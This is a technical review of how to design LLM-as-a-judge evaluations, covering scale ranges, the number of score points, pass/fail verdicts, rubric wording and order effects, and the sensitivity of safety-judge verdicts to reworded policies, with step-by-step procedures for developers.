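The seventeen judges differed far more than the ordinary ranges did. Kim and colleagues had each judge score GPT-5-mini's answers to science and competition maths questions on two ranges, 0 to 5 and 0.74 to 1.48. Between the two ranges, 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 12.7% for GPT-5.4, 22.7% for GPT-5-mini, 88.0% for Gemma-3-4B and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. Larger models were usually steadier, but 94.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's scores moved by that much, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 was steadier than the 32-billion one.

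A judge can rank answers well even if its scores shift greatly with the range. Gemma-3-4B scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half, which is only slightly worse than GPT-5-mini's 91.3%. But changing the range moved Gemma's scores by an average of 54 normalized points, compared with 6 for GPT-5-mini. A pass mark set for Gemma on one range would therefore be meaningless on any other.

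The language of the prompt also affected how many scores changed. When GPT-5-mini judged English answers to programming tasks with Korean instructions, the share of scores that changed rose from 19% to 47% on the 0.74-to-1.48 scale, but only from 8% to 11% on the 0-to-10 scale.

### Agreement with people on three ranges

Kim and colleagues show that scores depend on the range, but not which range gives the best scores. Judging that requires an outside standard, such as human ratings. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, covered sentence similarity, toxicity, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and MT-Bench answers. The students scored every item on all three scales, in random order, with about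 a week or more between sessions on the same dataset.

The researchers averaged the students' scores and the models' scores separately for each item, then calculated the ICC between the two sets of averages. It was 0.853 on the 0 to 5 scale, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. The average gap between people and models was 11.1%, 12.2% and 11.5% of the range. They conclude that 0 to 5 gives the best agreement overall and that 0 to 10 is the weakest choice.

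These results are evidence about the range but not the number of points, because Li and colleagues allowed fractions on all three scales. A rater on the 0-to-5 scale could give 3.7, so the finding doesn't support replacing a ten-point scale with five or six whole numbers. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), for example, nonetheless adopts a 0-to-5 scale with a pass mark of 4.0 because recent work found it to be the "best-aligned discrete scale". Agreement across a whole range also gives little evidence about whether 4.0 is the right pass mark.

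The advantage of 0 to 5 is not uniform either. It had the highest ICC on four of the six benchmarks, but 0 to 100 was better for sentence similarity and 0 to 10 was better for MT-Bench:

| Benchmark | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
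| Truthfulness | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

MT-Bench is the closest of these to rating a chat assistant, so its result deserves some weight, but it rests on only 25 items. Li and colleagues report no confidence intervals, but they reran two of the judges at four temperatures, which gives a rough idea of how much the ICC can vary. Gemini's ICC on the 0-to-100 scale ranged from 0.704 to 0.784. That spread of 0.08 is larger than the difference of about 0.05 between the best and worst scales in the pooled result. However, 0 to 5 beat 0 to 10 in all eight comparisons. This makes the difference between those two scales harder to dismiss as noise from the judges, although all eight comparisons used the same human scores.

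The human scores may partly explain the 0-to-10 scale's poor result. For the six men, agreement with the models was 0.839 on the 0-to-5 scale and 0.751 on the 0-to-10 scale. For the six women, it was 0.831 and 0.805. The men also agreed less with each other on the 0-to-10 scale than on the other scales, while the models agreed with each other slightly more. With groups this small, one or two people who used the 0-to-10 scale unusually could account for much of the result.

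The prompts are another possible confound. The paper prints the MT-Bench prompt with a 0-to-5 scale and a verbal label for each band, such as "Good" for 3.1 to 4.0, but doesn't give the bands for the other ranges. If the labels didn't scale consistently with the numbers, they could account for some of the differences between ranges.

The choice of judge mattered more than the choice of scale. On the 0-to-5 scale, GPT-4o's ICC with the human average was 0.816, compared with 0.596 for the much smaller Mistral-7B. A 0-to-5 scale is a reasonable default, but a developer whose 0-to-10 scale works has little reason to switch. Neither Li et al. nor Kim et al. tested the 1-to-10 range that MT-Bench made familiar.

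### Numbers that change the question

The numbers on a scale can affect people's ratings even when the number of steps and the labels stay the same. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, reported a survey of 1,032 German adults who rated their success in life on an 11-point ladder from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". Some people saw the steps numbered from 0 to 10 and others from −5 to 5. Of those who saw 0 to 10, 34% chose one of the six lowest steps, compared with 13% of those who saw −5 to 5. With both versions scored from 0 to 10, the mean was 6.4 for the 0 to 10 numbering and 7.3 for the −5 to 5 numbering.

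They argue that the numbers changed what people took the bottom label to mean. "Not at all successful" suggests the absence of success next to a 0, but outright failure next to a −5. The effect was about as large when students rated their parents, so reluctance to give oneself a negative score probably doesn't explain it.

A smaller experiment with 22 students supports the explanation. The students read that a person had rated satisfaction with their own health one step above the bottom of the scale, then estimated how often that person had seen a doctor in the past month. The average estimate was 1.0 visits when the rating was 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 2.2 visits when it was −4 on a scale from −5 to 5.

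Kim and colleagues don't make the same comparison for a language model, but their data allow it. GPT-5-mini's mean score was higher on the range from −5 to 5 than on 0 to 10, by 4.3 points on Arena-Hard, 5.0 on WildBench (another set of user requests) and 6.9 on WritingBench. On the maths, science and programming benchmarks, the differences were small and went in both directions. The judge may be associating negative numbers with bad answers, as people do. But the prompt had no labels at the ends of the range, so other explanations are possible.

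Schwarz and colleagues recommend numbering a scale from 0 upward if it measures how much of something is present, such as helpfulness, and from negative to positive if it runs between two opposites. A judge asked whether a new response is worse or better than an old one could therefore use a scale from −3 to 3, with 0 for no difference.

### How many points are useful

A scale with too few points gives responses of different quality the same score, while one with too many requires distinctions the judge can't make reliably. In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant on five aspects of its service. Everyone used eleven scales, one for each number of points from 2 to 11 and one from 0 to 100. Most participants repeated the questionnaire one to three weeks later.

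The correlation between the two sessions was 0.88 on the two-point scale, 0.86 with three points and 0.91 with five. It was highest, at 0.94, with eight or nine points, and fell to 0.90 on the 0-to-100 scale. The differences between the five-point scale and the longer ones were not statistically significant. Scales with few points also did worse at separating people who were satisfied overall from those who weren't. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points, but warn against generalizing to other kinds of raters.

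That warning applies to language models. One argument for about seven points is that people can distinguish only about seven levels of a single quality, and there is no particular reason to expect a language model to have the same limit. Still, some of the pattern follows from arithmetic alone. Suppose a judge's impressions follow a normal curve and the cut points are in the best possible places. A two-point scale then preserves 64% of the information the impressions carry for detecting a small difference between two assistants' averages. Three points preserve 81%, five 92%, seven 96% and ten 98%. The benefit of adding points therefore shrinks quickly for any judge.

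Godfrey and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-4o rated how relevant documents were to search queries. They sorted the documents by score and measured the ranking with NDCG@10, which is 1 when the top ten results are in the ideal order. The average over their ten public datasets was 0.527 with a two-point scale, 0.558 with three points, 0.568 with five, 0.574 with seven and 0.571 with eleven. Two points gave the worst ranking on nine of the ten. On the other, a collection of arguments about controversial questions, two points did best and eleven did worst.

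A judge may also use only a few of its available points meaningfully. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) cites a 2024 test in which GPT-4 rated answers about meetings from 1 to 10. Compared with human scores, its ratings separated only three levels of quality: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. The paper therefore used a scale of 0, 1 and 2. For a judge like this, a pass mark of 7 is arbitrary, because people would find responses scoring 6 and 9 about equally good. Another judge or task could have more levels, so it is worth testing this before shortening the scale, since scores can be merged later but not split.

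### Pass or fail

Some practitioners would avoid the problem by using only two categories. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025), on the engineer Hamel Husain's website hamel.dev, argues that raters disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, that they choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions, and that graded ratings need larger samples to detect a difference. To track gradual progress, it suggests splitting a quality into several yes-or-no checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in the response.

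The strongest argument for a yes-or-no question is that it forces the developer to decide what is acceptable. It also avoids rescaling scores and searching for a pass mark, although the judge can still be too strict or too lenient.

The claim about sample size is doubtful. Under the same assumptions as before, a pass/fail verdict preserves 64% of the information when half the responses pass, so the developer would need about 1.6 times as many responses to match the precision of the full impressions. When 90% pass, it preserves only about 34%, and the developer would need about 2.9 times as many. Pass/fail can make up for this only if the judge is much less consistent when it gives graded scores. Improvements that don't cross the pass mark also leave the verdicts unchanged. If a new version raises every 3 to a 6 and the pass mark is 7, its pass rate stays the same.

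The evidence that judges are more consistent with two categories is weaker than it looks. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had language models check research reports against written criteria, using either two verdicts or three, with the third for partial credit. Agreement with people, measured by macro F1 (an accuracy measure that gives each category equal weight), was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell responses apart. But random guessing would score about 0.50 with two equally common categories and 0.33 with three, so much of the drop may come from having another category.

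*SLR-Eval* (2026) found a much smaller difference. Its judges assessed whether software designs met specific criteria, and each of the 39,698 response-criterion pairs received nine judgments. Two judgments of the same pair agreed 94.1% of the time on whether the design satisfied the criterion. Agreement fell to 92.3% when the comparison also distinguished designs that contradicted the criterion from those that merely failed to satisfy it. These figures measure agreement among judges rather than with people, but they suggest that adding a clearly defined third category reduces agreement only slightly.

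Asking a yes-or-no question can make a judge more lenient. In Yu, Li and colleagues' *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), four small open models judged whether passages were relevant to search queries, using either two levels or four. The models matched the exact human label less well with four levels. But when the researchers merged those four levels into two, the models overrated fewer passages than when they had only two options. A likely reason is that the four-level scale included "Related", which the merged version counted as not relevant. The two-level scale had no such option, so the models may often have called passages that were on topic but unhelpful "relevant".

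Pass/fail is better for decisions with a clear requirement, especially when the developer can write the requirement as several separate checks. It discards too much information for ranking responses or measuring gradual improvement. If the same scores have to serve both purposes, a graded scale with a well-described pass mark is safer, since the developer can still convert its scores to pass or fail.

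### A procedure for choosing a scale

1. **Start with the decision.** Use pass/fail if each response simply has to meet a requirement. Use a graded scale to select, rank or compare responses by quality.

2. **Choose an ordinary range.** Scales of 0 to 5 and 0 to 10 are both reasonable. Avoid narrow ranges and decimal endpoints, and use negative numbers only when the scale runs between two opposites.

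3. **Set the number of points separately.** Five to ten is a sensible starting point for a graded scale. Tell the judge whether it may use fractions, because a 0-to-5 scale with tenths is very different from one with six whole numbers.

4. **Explain the ends of the scale.** State what earns the maximum and the minimum, in terms that suit the task. For open-ended work, "meets every request and needs no correction" is more usable than "perfect". The wording and order of the other score descriptions also matter, and the next section deals with them.

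5. **Try two candidate scales on the same responses.** A pilot of 100 to 200 responses should include poor and middling ones, and most should come from models other than the judge. Score every response twice on each scale. If 6% of the scores move by more than 10 normalized points between two runs on one scale, and 10% move between scales, then most of the movement could be rerun noise.

6. **Compare the scales on the decision itself.** Have people assess some of the same responses. For a pass mark, count how often the judge passes a response that people would reject, and the reverse. For selection, count ties among the top responses and check whether people agree with the judge's choice. If two scales do equally well, choose the one with fewer points to describe.

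7. **Keep the scale fixed, and report it with the scores.** If it has to change later, score a shared set of responses on both the old and new scales. Set the new pass mark where it best reproduces the old decisions, even if the conversion formula puts it somewhere else.

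## Writing the rubric: how wording, order and labels change scores

After choosing a scale, a developer has to write a rubric that tells the judge how to use the scale. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, treats one judge with two different rubrics as two different evaluators.

Some changes to a rubric alter the standard. If the developer adds "deduct points for any factual error", responses with errors should score lower. Other changes alter only the presentation, such as listing the scores from 10 down to 1 or replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from", and these should leave scores the same. In practice, judges often change their scores when only the presentation has changed, and some barely adjust them when the standard has.

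### Why the same judge needs both tests

Most tests of judges check only that irrelevant changes leave the verdict alone. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that this can't establish that a judge measures the right thing, because a thermometer stuck at one reading would also pass. They use two rates:

S = the share of meaning-preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged

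R = the share of meaning-changing edits that change the verdict

A judge that gives every response a 7 has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Neither rate limits the other, so a high S is no evidence of a high R. Averaging them doesn't help, since both of these useless judges would get 0.5. The rates also have to come from the same judge at the same setting. Chen, Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a graded score and applied their own cut-off to turn it into a verdict. Moving the cut-off raises one rate and lowers the other, so they compared judges at cut-offs where S was at least 0.90.

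The edits changed the text under judgment, not the rubric. The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the formatting, register or clause order. Others made the claim overreach, for example by extending a finding about one river basin to all basins, or by deleting "may". Three annotators who didn't know which sentence had been edited decided whether the claim's meaning had changed. Across seven judges, the average S was 0.945 and the average R was 0.319. The most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of the meaningful changes, and the least sensitive, Llama 4 Scout, caught 9%. On average, the judges caught 45% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier and 21% of those that removed a hedge.

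The true R may be somewhat higher, because a judge can detect a change that is too small to alter its verdict. The experiment also covers only one kind of judgment. Still, all seven judges would have received excellent scores on a test that measured only stability.

The same pair of tests works on rubrics if the developer keeps the response fixed and edits the instructions. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran the second test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It judged answers to health questions against criteria written by clinicians, then against the same criteria with their meaning reversed. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. The test itself may account for some of the unchanged verdicts, because an answer that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "advises against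 the drug". That is unlikely to explain such low rates, though. A developer who had only paraphrased the criteria might have concluded that the judge was stable and missed the problem.

### Order, labels and reference answers

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, varied how a 5-point rubric was presented. Their baseline prompt described the scores in order from 1 to 5, used ordinary numerals and included no reference answer. They listed the descriptions from 5 to 1 or in random order, and replaced the numerals with letters (E to A) or Roman numerals. Separately, they added a reference answer, which the prompt labeled as worth 5 points. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human ratings.

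| Judge | Listed 5 to 1 | Random order | Letters | Roman numerals | Reference answer worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24% | 23% | 18% | 17% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24% | 31% | 20% | 20% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | 29% | 26% | 25% | 29% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% | 35% | 31% | 33% | 36% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 31% | 28% | 25% | 22% | 35% |

Most of these changes were small. With the descriptions in descending order, the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average. Li, Dou and colleagues don't report rerunning the baseline prompt, so an unknown part of every figure is variation that would occur even if the same prompt were run twice.

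The judges' agreement with people changed much less than the individual scores. GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.567 with the baseline prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 with the four changes to order and labels. Reordering the descriptions therefore changes many scores by a point without making the judge clearly better or worse.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional choices, such as descending order or letter grades, but their evidence is thin. Roman numerals raised GPT-4o's rank correlation on all four datasets but lowered Qwen3-8B's on all four. Most of the gains were around 0.02 or less, and they report no confidence intervals. They also warn that random order tends to harm every judge, yet it raised GPT-4o's correlation on three of the four datasets. Ordinary numerals in ascending order remain a sensible default unless a developer's own pilot shows that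 something else works better.

Unlike the other changes, adding a reference answer alters the standard by showing the judge what a good response contains, so some scores ought to change. Agreement with people generally improved when the reference answer was worth full marks. But when the reference was labelled as worth between 1 and 4 points, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give the response a similar score. A developer who includes a reference answer should use a full-mark one. For open-ended requests, it is also worth telling the judge that other approaches can earn full marks, although the experiment didn't test that instruction.

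### Score descriptions as multiple-choice options

Position effects are familiar from pairwise comparisons, where a judge may favor whichever response comes first. They may also occur in pointwise ratings, where the judge sees only one response. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that a judge given a list of score descriptions is answering a multiple-choice question, and may favor options in certain positions.

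One study used balanced permutation to separate a judge's bias toward a position from its bias toward a score. For a 5-point rubric, this meant rotating the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 to start at each score in turn, then doing the same with the reversed list. Across the ten orderings, each score appears exactly twice in each position. If position doesn't matter, the judge should choose each position 20% of the time.

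One study tested six open models on 2,816 items. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the score listed last 31.4% of the time and the score listed first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, choosing it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. A judge like Gemma-3-27B therefore gives too many 5s when the scores are listed from 1 to 5, and too many 1s when they are listed from 5 to 1.

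Averaging a response's score over the ten orderings, called balanced permutation, cancels position bias. It doesn't cancel a bias toward a particular score, such as GPT-4o's toward 4 in Li, Dou and colleagues' data. It also doesn't guarantee better agreement with human ratings. Xu and colleagues compared it with ten repetitions of the usual order, using six judges and two datasets. Balanced permutation correlated significantly better with human ratings in eight of the twelve cases, by 0.02 to 0.08, mostly for the strongly biased judges. The other four differences were not significant.

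Ten random orderings did about as well as exactly balanced ones. Three balanced orderings achieved 70% of the gain and five achieved 87%, whereas repeating the usual order ten times achieved 8%. Telling the judge to ignore the order had almost no effect on its position preference, and writing the descriptions as prose strengthened it. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the preference by about a third.

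The order of the criteria also affects scores. When one prompt asked for separate scores on several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, moving a criterion up or down the list changed its average score in 58 of 60 tests, by up to 0.8 points on a 5-point scale. Judging each criterion in its own prompt avoids this but takes more prompts, and it may not make the verdicts more accurate. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models applied yes-or-no criteria to answers in RiceChem, a chemistry grading dataset, and their accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between judging the criteria together and separately.

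Xu and colleagues also report that replacing the fixed order with the balanced average changed the top-ranked response for 15% to 41% of prompts. They attribute this to the ordering, but some of the changes may be broken ties. With a fixed order and little randomness, four candidates often get the same whole number, while an average over ten orderings gives fractions that separate them. The top choice still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts with GPT-OSS-120B, which showed almost no position preference. Averaging over a few orderings is therefore useful for selecting a response even when the judge has no position bias.

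### Paraphrased instructions

Rewording the text around the scale can also change a judge's scores. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote four paraphrases of each of several common judge prompts and ran all five versions on five models. They measured agreement between versions with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For MT-Bench's 1-to-10 prompt, kappa was 0.28, 0.70 lower than when they reran a single wording. Kappa was higher, at 0.69, for a 1-to-5 prompt about whether an answer followed from its evidence.

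The contrast exaggerates the weakness of the longer scale, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 7 and an 8 as a complete disagreement, just like a 2 and a 9, and small slips are more likely with ten categories. The paraphrases also may not have been fully equivalent, since annotators rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. Still, the large drop from the rerun figure suggests that scores depend more on wording when the question is a vague one about overall quality.

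Choosing the best of the five prompt versions improved the correlation with human scores only a little, as with the order of descriptions. On three datasets, the correlation was 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 for the original prompt, and 0.44, 0.49 and 0.49 for the best version.

### Safety verdicts under a rewritten policy

Small wording changes matter most when a single verdict has consequences. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) studies judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then return "safe" or "unsafe". The study is unusually careful because it tests both kinds of change and measures how much verdicts vary between identical runs.

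Weng and colleagues rewrote the policy in three ways that preserved its meaning: they rearranged the syntax, substituted synonyms of equal force, and moved exceptions from the relevant clauses to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and risk threshold. The researchers also ran the original policy three times. The excess in the table is the share of verdicts that changed after a rewrite minus the share that differed between those three runs.

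The opposite test replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks. For example, "any violation" became "clear and significant violations".

| Judge | Changed on rerun | Excess, all equivalent rewrites | Excess, exceptions moved | Changed, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
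| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The results for GPT-5.4-mini show why the reruns are necessary. Between 7% and 9% of the model's verdicts changed after a rewrite, but nearly as many changed on a rerun with the same wording, so the rewrite itself may have had little effect.

In the study by Weng and colleagues, strict-to-lenient switches changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, all but one of them in the expected direction, while no equivalent rewrite caused an excess above about 10%. These results don't support the study's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes "with comparable strength". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, goes further and cites the study as evidence that judges broadly fail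 the threshold test too, although the judges in the study passed it.

The paper also reports that 18% to 43% of the verdicts that changed after an equivalent rewrite were on clear-cut cases. These percentages include rerun noise. GPT-5.6-sol's figure is 31%, even though it had no excess changes beyond that noise.

A more defensible reading is that these judges follow the policy, but changes in its wording cause an error of a few percent, which the strongest judge doesn't show. A few percent is still a problem for a safety gate. In one case, a judge called a record unsafe four times in a row, then called it safe after the researchers moved an unrelated exception. A developer also can't rely on a result published for a different policy. Among the four smaller judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by equivalent rewrites of the first policy and the most affected by rewrites of a second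 one.

### Two answers under three rubrics

The rubric also determines how much of the scoring standard the judge has to supply. Suppose a user asks how a central bank's decisions affect their mortgage payments, and a judge has to score two answers. The plain answer is correct and covers both variable-rate and fixed-rate loans, but it doesn't explain its technical terms or give any figures. The lively answer also covers both types of loan, explains its terms and works through an example, but wrongly states that the central bank sets mortgage rates itself.

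If the prompt is only "rate the answer from 1 to 10", the judge must decide which qualities count, how to weigh them and what a 7 means. Two judges could both follow that instruction, yet one could give a plain answer an 8 and a lively one a 6 while the other did the reverse.

The developer can describe every score instead:

| Score | Description |
|---|---|
| 10 | Correct, covers both kinds of loan, easy for a newcomer, includes a worked example |
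| 9 | As for 10, but without a worked example |
| 8 | Correct and covers both kinds of loan, but uses unexplained terms |
| 7 | Correct and clear, but covers only one kind of loan |
| 6 | Correct, but covers only one kind of loan and uses unexplained terms |
| 5 | One minor error in an answer otherwise worth 8 or more |
| 4 | Several minor errors, or one in an answer otherwise worth 6 or 7 |
| 3 | One error that could make a borrower misjudge their payments |
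| 2 | Several such errors |
| 1 | Wrong throughout, or off topic |

The plain answer now gets 8. The lively one gets 5 if the judge considers its error minor, or 3 if the judge thinks it could mislead a borrower. The developer has settled the main trade-off by ruling that any error lowers the score more than unexplained terms do, but the judge still has to classify the error, and that choice changes the score by two points. The descriptions also don't make this an interval scale. Adding a worked example and removing a misleading error can each raise the score by one point, but nothing suggests that they improve the answer equally.

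The third option is a checklist of yes-or-no criteria with weights:

score = 10 × (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The table applies three sets of weights to the same verdicts.

| Criterion | Plain answer | Lively answer | Equal weights | Accuracy first | Beginners first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how a rate rise affects variable-rate payments | Yes | Yes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
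| Explains what happens to fixed-rate loans | Yes | Yes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Contains no factual errors | Yes | No | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Explains its technical terms | No | Yes | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Works through an example with figures | No | Yes | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Score, plain answer** | | | **6** | **8** | **5** |
| **Score, lively answer** | | | **8** | **7** | **9** |

The judge now has little discretion, and two judges will probably agree on all ten verdicts. However, which answer wins depends on the weights. Equal weights are also a choice, and here they favor the lively answer.

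How the developer divides the criteria also affects the score. Suppose they split "contains no factual errors" into three criteria, for errors about central banks, lenders and loans, and weight all seven criteria equally. The plain answer then meets five of the seven, and its score rises from 6 to 7.1, above a pass mark of 7, even though neither the answer nor the standard has changed.

A checklist also gives no weight to qualities it doesn't list. This one has no criterion for length, so a 3,000-word answer could score 10. And a weighted sum treats the criteria as independent, which Chen, Han and colleagues identify as a source of false credit. If the lively answer's error were in its worked example, the answer would still earn the points for including an example.

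### Where the weights come from

According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), existing rubric judges typically weight all criteria equally, although a judge can check a length limit far more reliably than tone. The paper proposes accounting for the judge's uncertainty. This could make scores steadier, but giving less weight to criteria that are hard to judge also shifts the standard towards those that are easy to check. If tone is important to users, it is better to improve the wording of the tone criterion than to reduce its weight.

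Other projects weight criteria by importance. *SLR-Eval* had three models rate each criterion's importance from 1 to 3. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) uses 3,934 criteria, 415 of which have negative weights that subtract points for faults. Asking a model for weights can bring back the order effects that the checklist was supposed to avoid. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a model compare the importance of two criteria in both display orders and flags pairs where the answer changes with the order.

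Weights of this kind at least tend not to amplify the noisiest verdicts. In *Autorubric* (2026), two judges checked research reports against 931 criteria and agreed least on those with the lowest weight.

### When detail helps and when it hurts

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest experiment on the content of checklists. An agent inspected an invented company's cloud systems and reported security problems. The researchers had planted the problems, so they knew which of the 72 reports were correct. A report passed only if it met every criterion.

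A judge using six hand-written criteria passed 96% of the correct reports and rejected every flawed one. With twelve criteria written by a language model, it also rejected every flawed report but passed only 4% of the correct ones, because the criteria included things the task didn't require, such as advice on fixing the problems. Presenting the criteria as a single paragraph hardly changed the pass rates for correct reports, which were 98% and 4%. Using either of two other models as the judge changed the pass rates by only a few points.

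When the rubric was vague, pass rates varied widely between judges. With a general 1-to-5 scale and a pass mark of 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 5.5 passed 56% and Opus 5.5 passed 79%. With no criteria, Sonnet passed every correct report, but also every report that had missed a problem.

Adding criteria can therefore help or hurt, depending on what the criteria require. Going from two hand-written criteria to six raised the share of flawed reports caught from 52% to 100%, without lowering the share of correct reports passed. On RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked whether responses stick to their sources, going from three general criteria to ten raised the share of unfaithful responses caught only from 92.5% to 95%, while the share of faithful responses passed fell from 77.5% to 41%. Some of the added criteria forbade light inferences that the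 annotators had accepted and that are needed to answer a question from several passages.

Requiring responses to pass every criterion made this worse. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good responses on each of ten criteria, and the errors are independent, only about 60% of good responses (0.95¹⁰) would pass all ten. When the judge read the same ten RAGTruth criteria as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful responses. In the security task, 5.6% of correct reports passed a model-written checklist when they had to meet every criterion, and 69% passed when they could miss one.

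Asking a model to improve a rubric is risky for the same reason. After Asgari and colleagues had a model repeatedly review the hand-written criteria, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

The survey by Chen, Han and colleagues describes one study in which carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test for judges, from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved accuracy by an average of 27% on 1,147 difficult comparisons. Detail in a rubric helps when it is sound. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that combining score descriptions with reference answers was essential for agreement with people, and that step-by-step reasoning added little once the criteria were detailed.

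A long rubric is worth using if people have checked that each line reflects something the task requires. Otherwise, a short rubric or even an overall verdict may be better.

### A procedure for settling the wording

1. Write the rubric from the requirements of the task. On a graded scale, describe at least the two ends and the scores on either side of the pass mark. In a checklist, give each criterion one requirement that the judge can answer with yes or no, and avoid overlaps. Then score some responses that people consider good. If a criterion fails many of them, it probably demands something that nobody asked for.

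2. Permute it. Score about 200 responses with the original rubric, and then with three to five random orders of the score descriptions. If one prompt covers several criteria, shuffle those too. Run the original a second time to measure rerun noise.

3. Paraphrase it. Write three or four new versions, including one that moves any exceptions, and have two or three people confirm that they set the same standard. Also write a version that is deliberately stricter, and plant errors in some of the responses. These last two changes should lower the scores.

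4. Measure the shift. Subtract the share of scores that change on a rerun from the share that change with a new wording. With 200 responses, a share of 20% is accurate only to within five or six points, so treat small differences with caution. Record the change in the mean and the number of responses that cross the pass mark as well.

5. Respond to the result. If equivalent wordings change too many decisions, average the scores over three to five of them, or add a worked example at each end of the scale. If the stricter rubric or the planted errors don't lower the scores, averaging won't help, and the developer needs a clearer rubric or another judge.

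6. Freeze the rubric. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) describes a system that converts a rubric into a locked specification and then adjusts the distribution of scores. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it was generally robust to reordered and paraphrased rubrics. Even without such a system, the developer can store the exact prompt and stop anyone from editing it between evaluations. Choi and colleagues regard a restructured prompt as a new instrument that needs its own reliability test, and it may also need its own measurement model.

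7. Report the wording with the scores. Publish the full prompt, including the order of the descriptions, any reference answer, the weights and the rule for combining them, along with the judge's version and the shifts from step 4. *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting template for judges, also asks how the developer chose and validated the criteria, what they miss, and whether they changed after tuning.

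## Collecting scores and reading out a number

Once the scale and rubric are fixed, the developer can run the judge. The judge is a language model, which writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). Before writing each token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks one. When the next token is the score, nearly all the probability usually falls on a few numbers.

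Suppose the judge gives an answer about mortgage payments a probability of 0.55 for a score of 8 and 0.45 for a score of 7. At temperature zero, the software picks the most likely token, so the answer gets 8. At temperature 1, it samples a token according to these probabilities, so the answer gets 8 in 55% of runs and 7 in the rest. At temperatures in between, the answer gets 8 in more than 55% of runs, but not all. In each case, the developer receives a whole number and usually doesn't see the probabilities.

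### Clustering, ties and rerun noise

A judge clusters when it uses only a few of the available scores. It produces a tie when it gives two responses the same score, which is a fault if one response is better. Rerun noise is the variation in one response's score over identical runs. The three often occur together, but one can exist without the others. For example, a judge that gives every response an 8 clusters and produces ties but has no rerun noise. Scores picked at random from 1 to 10 are useless, even though they don't cluster and produce few ties.

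| Fault | How to measure it | What helps | What doesn't help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Count how often each score occurs | Harder prompts, a more demanding top score, another judge | Repeating the run |
| Ties | Count pairs of responses with equal scores | Using the judge's probabilities, or averaging several runs | Temperature zero |
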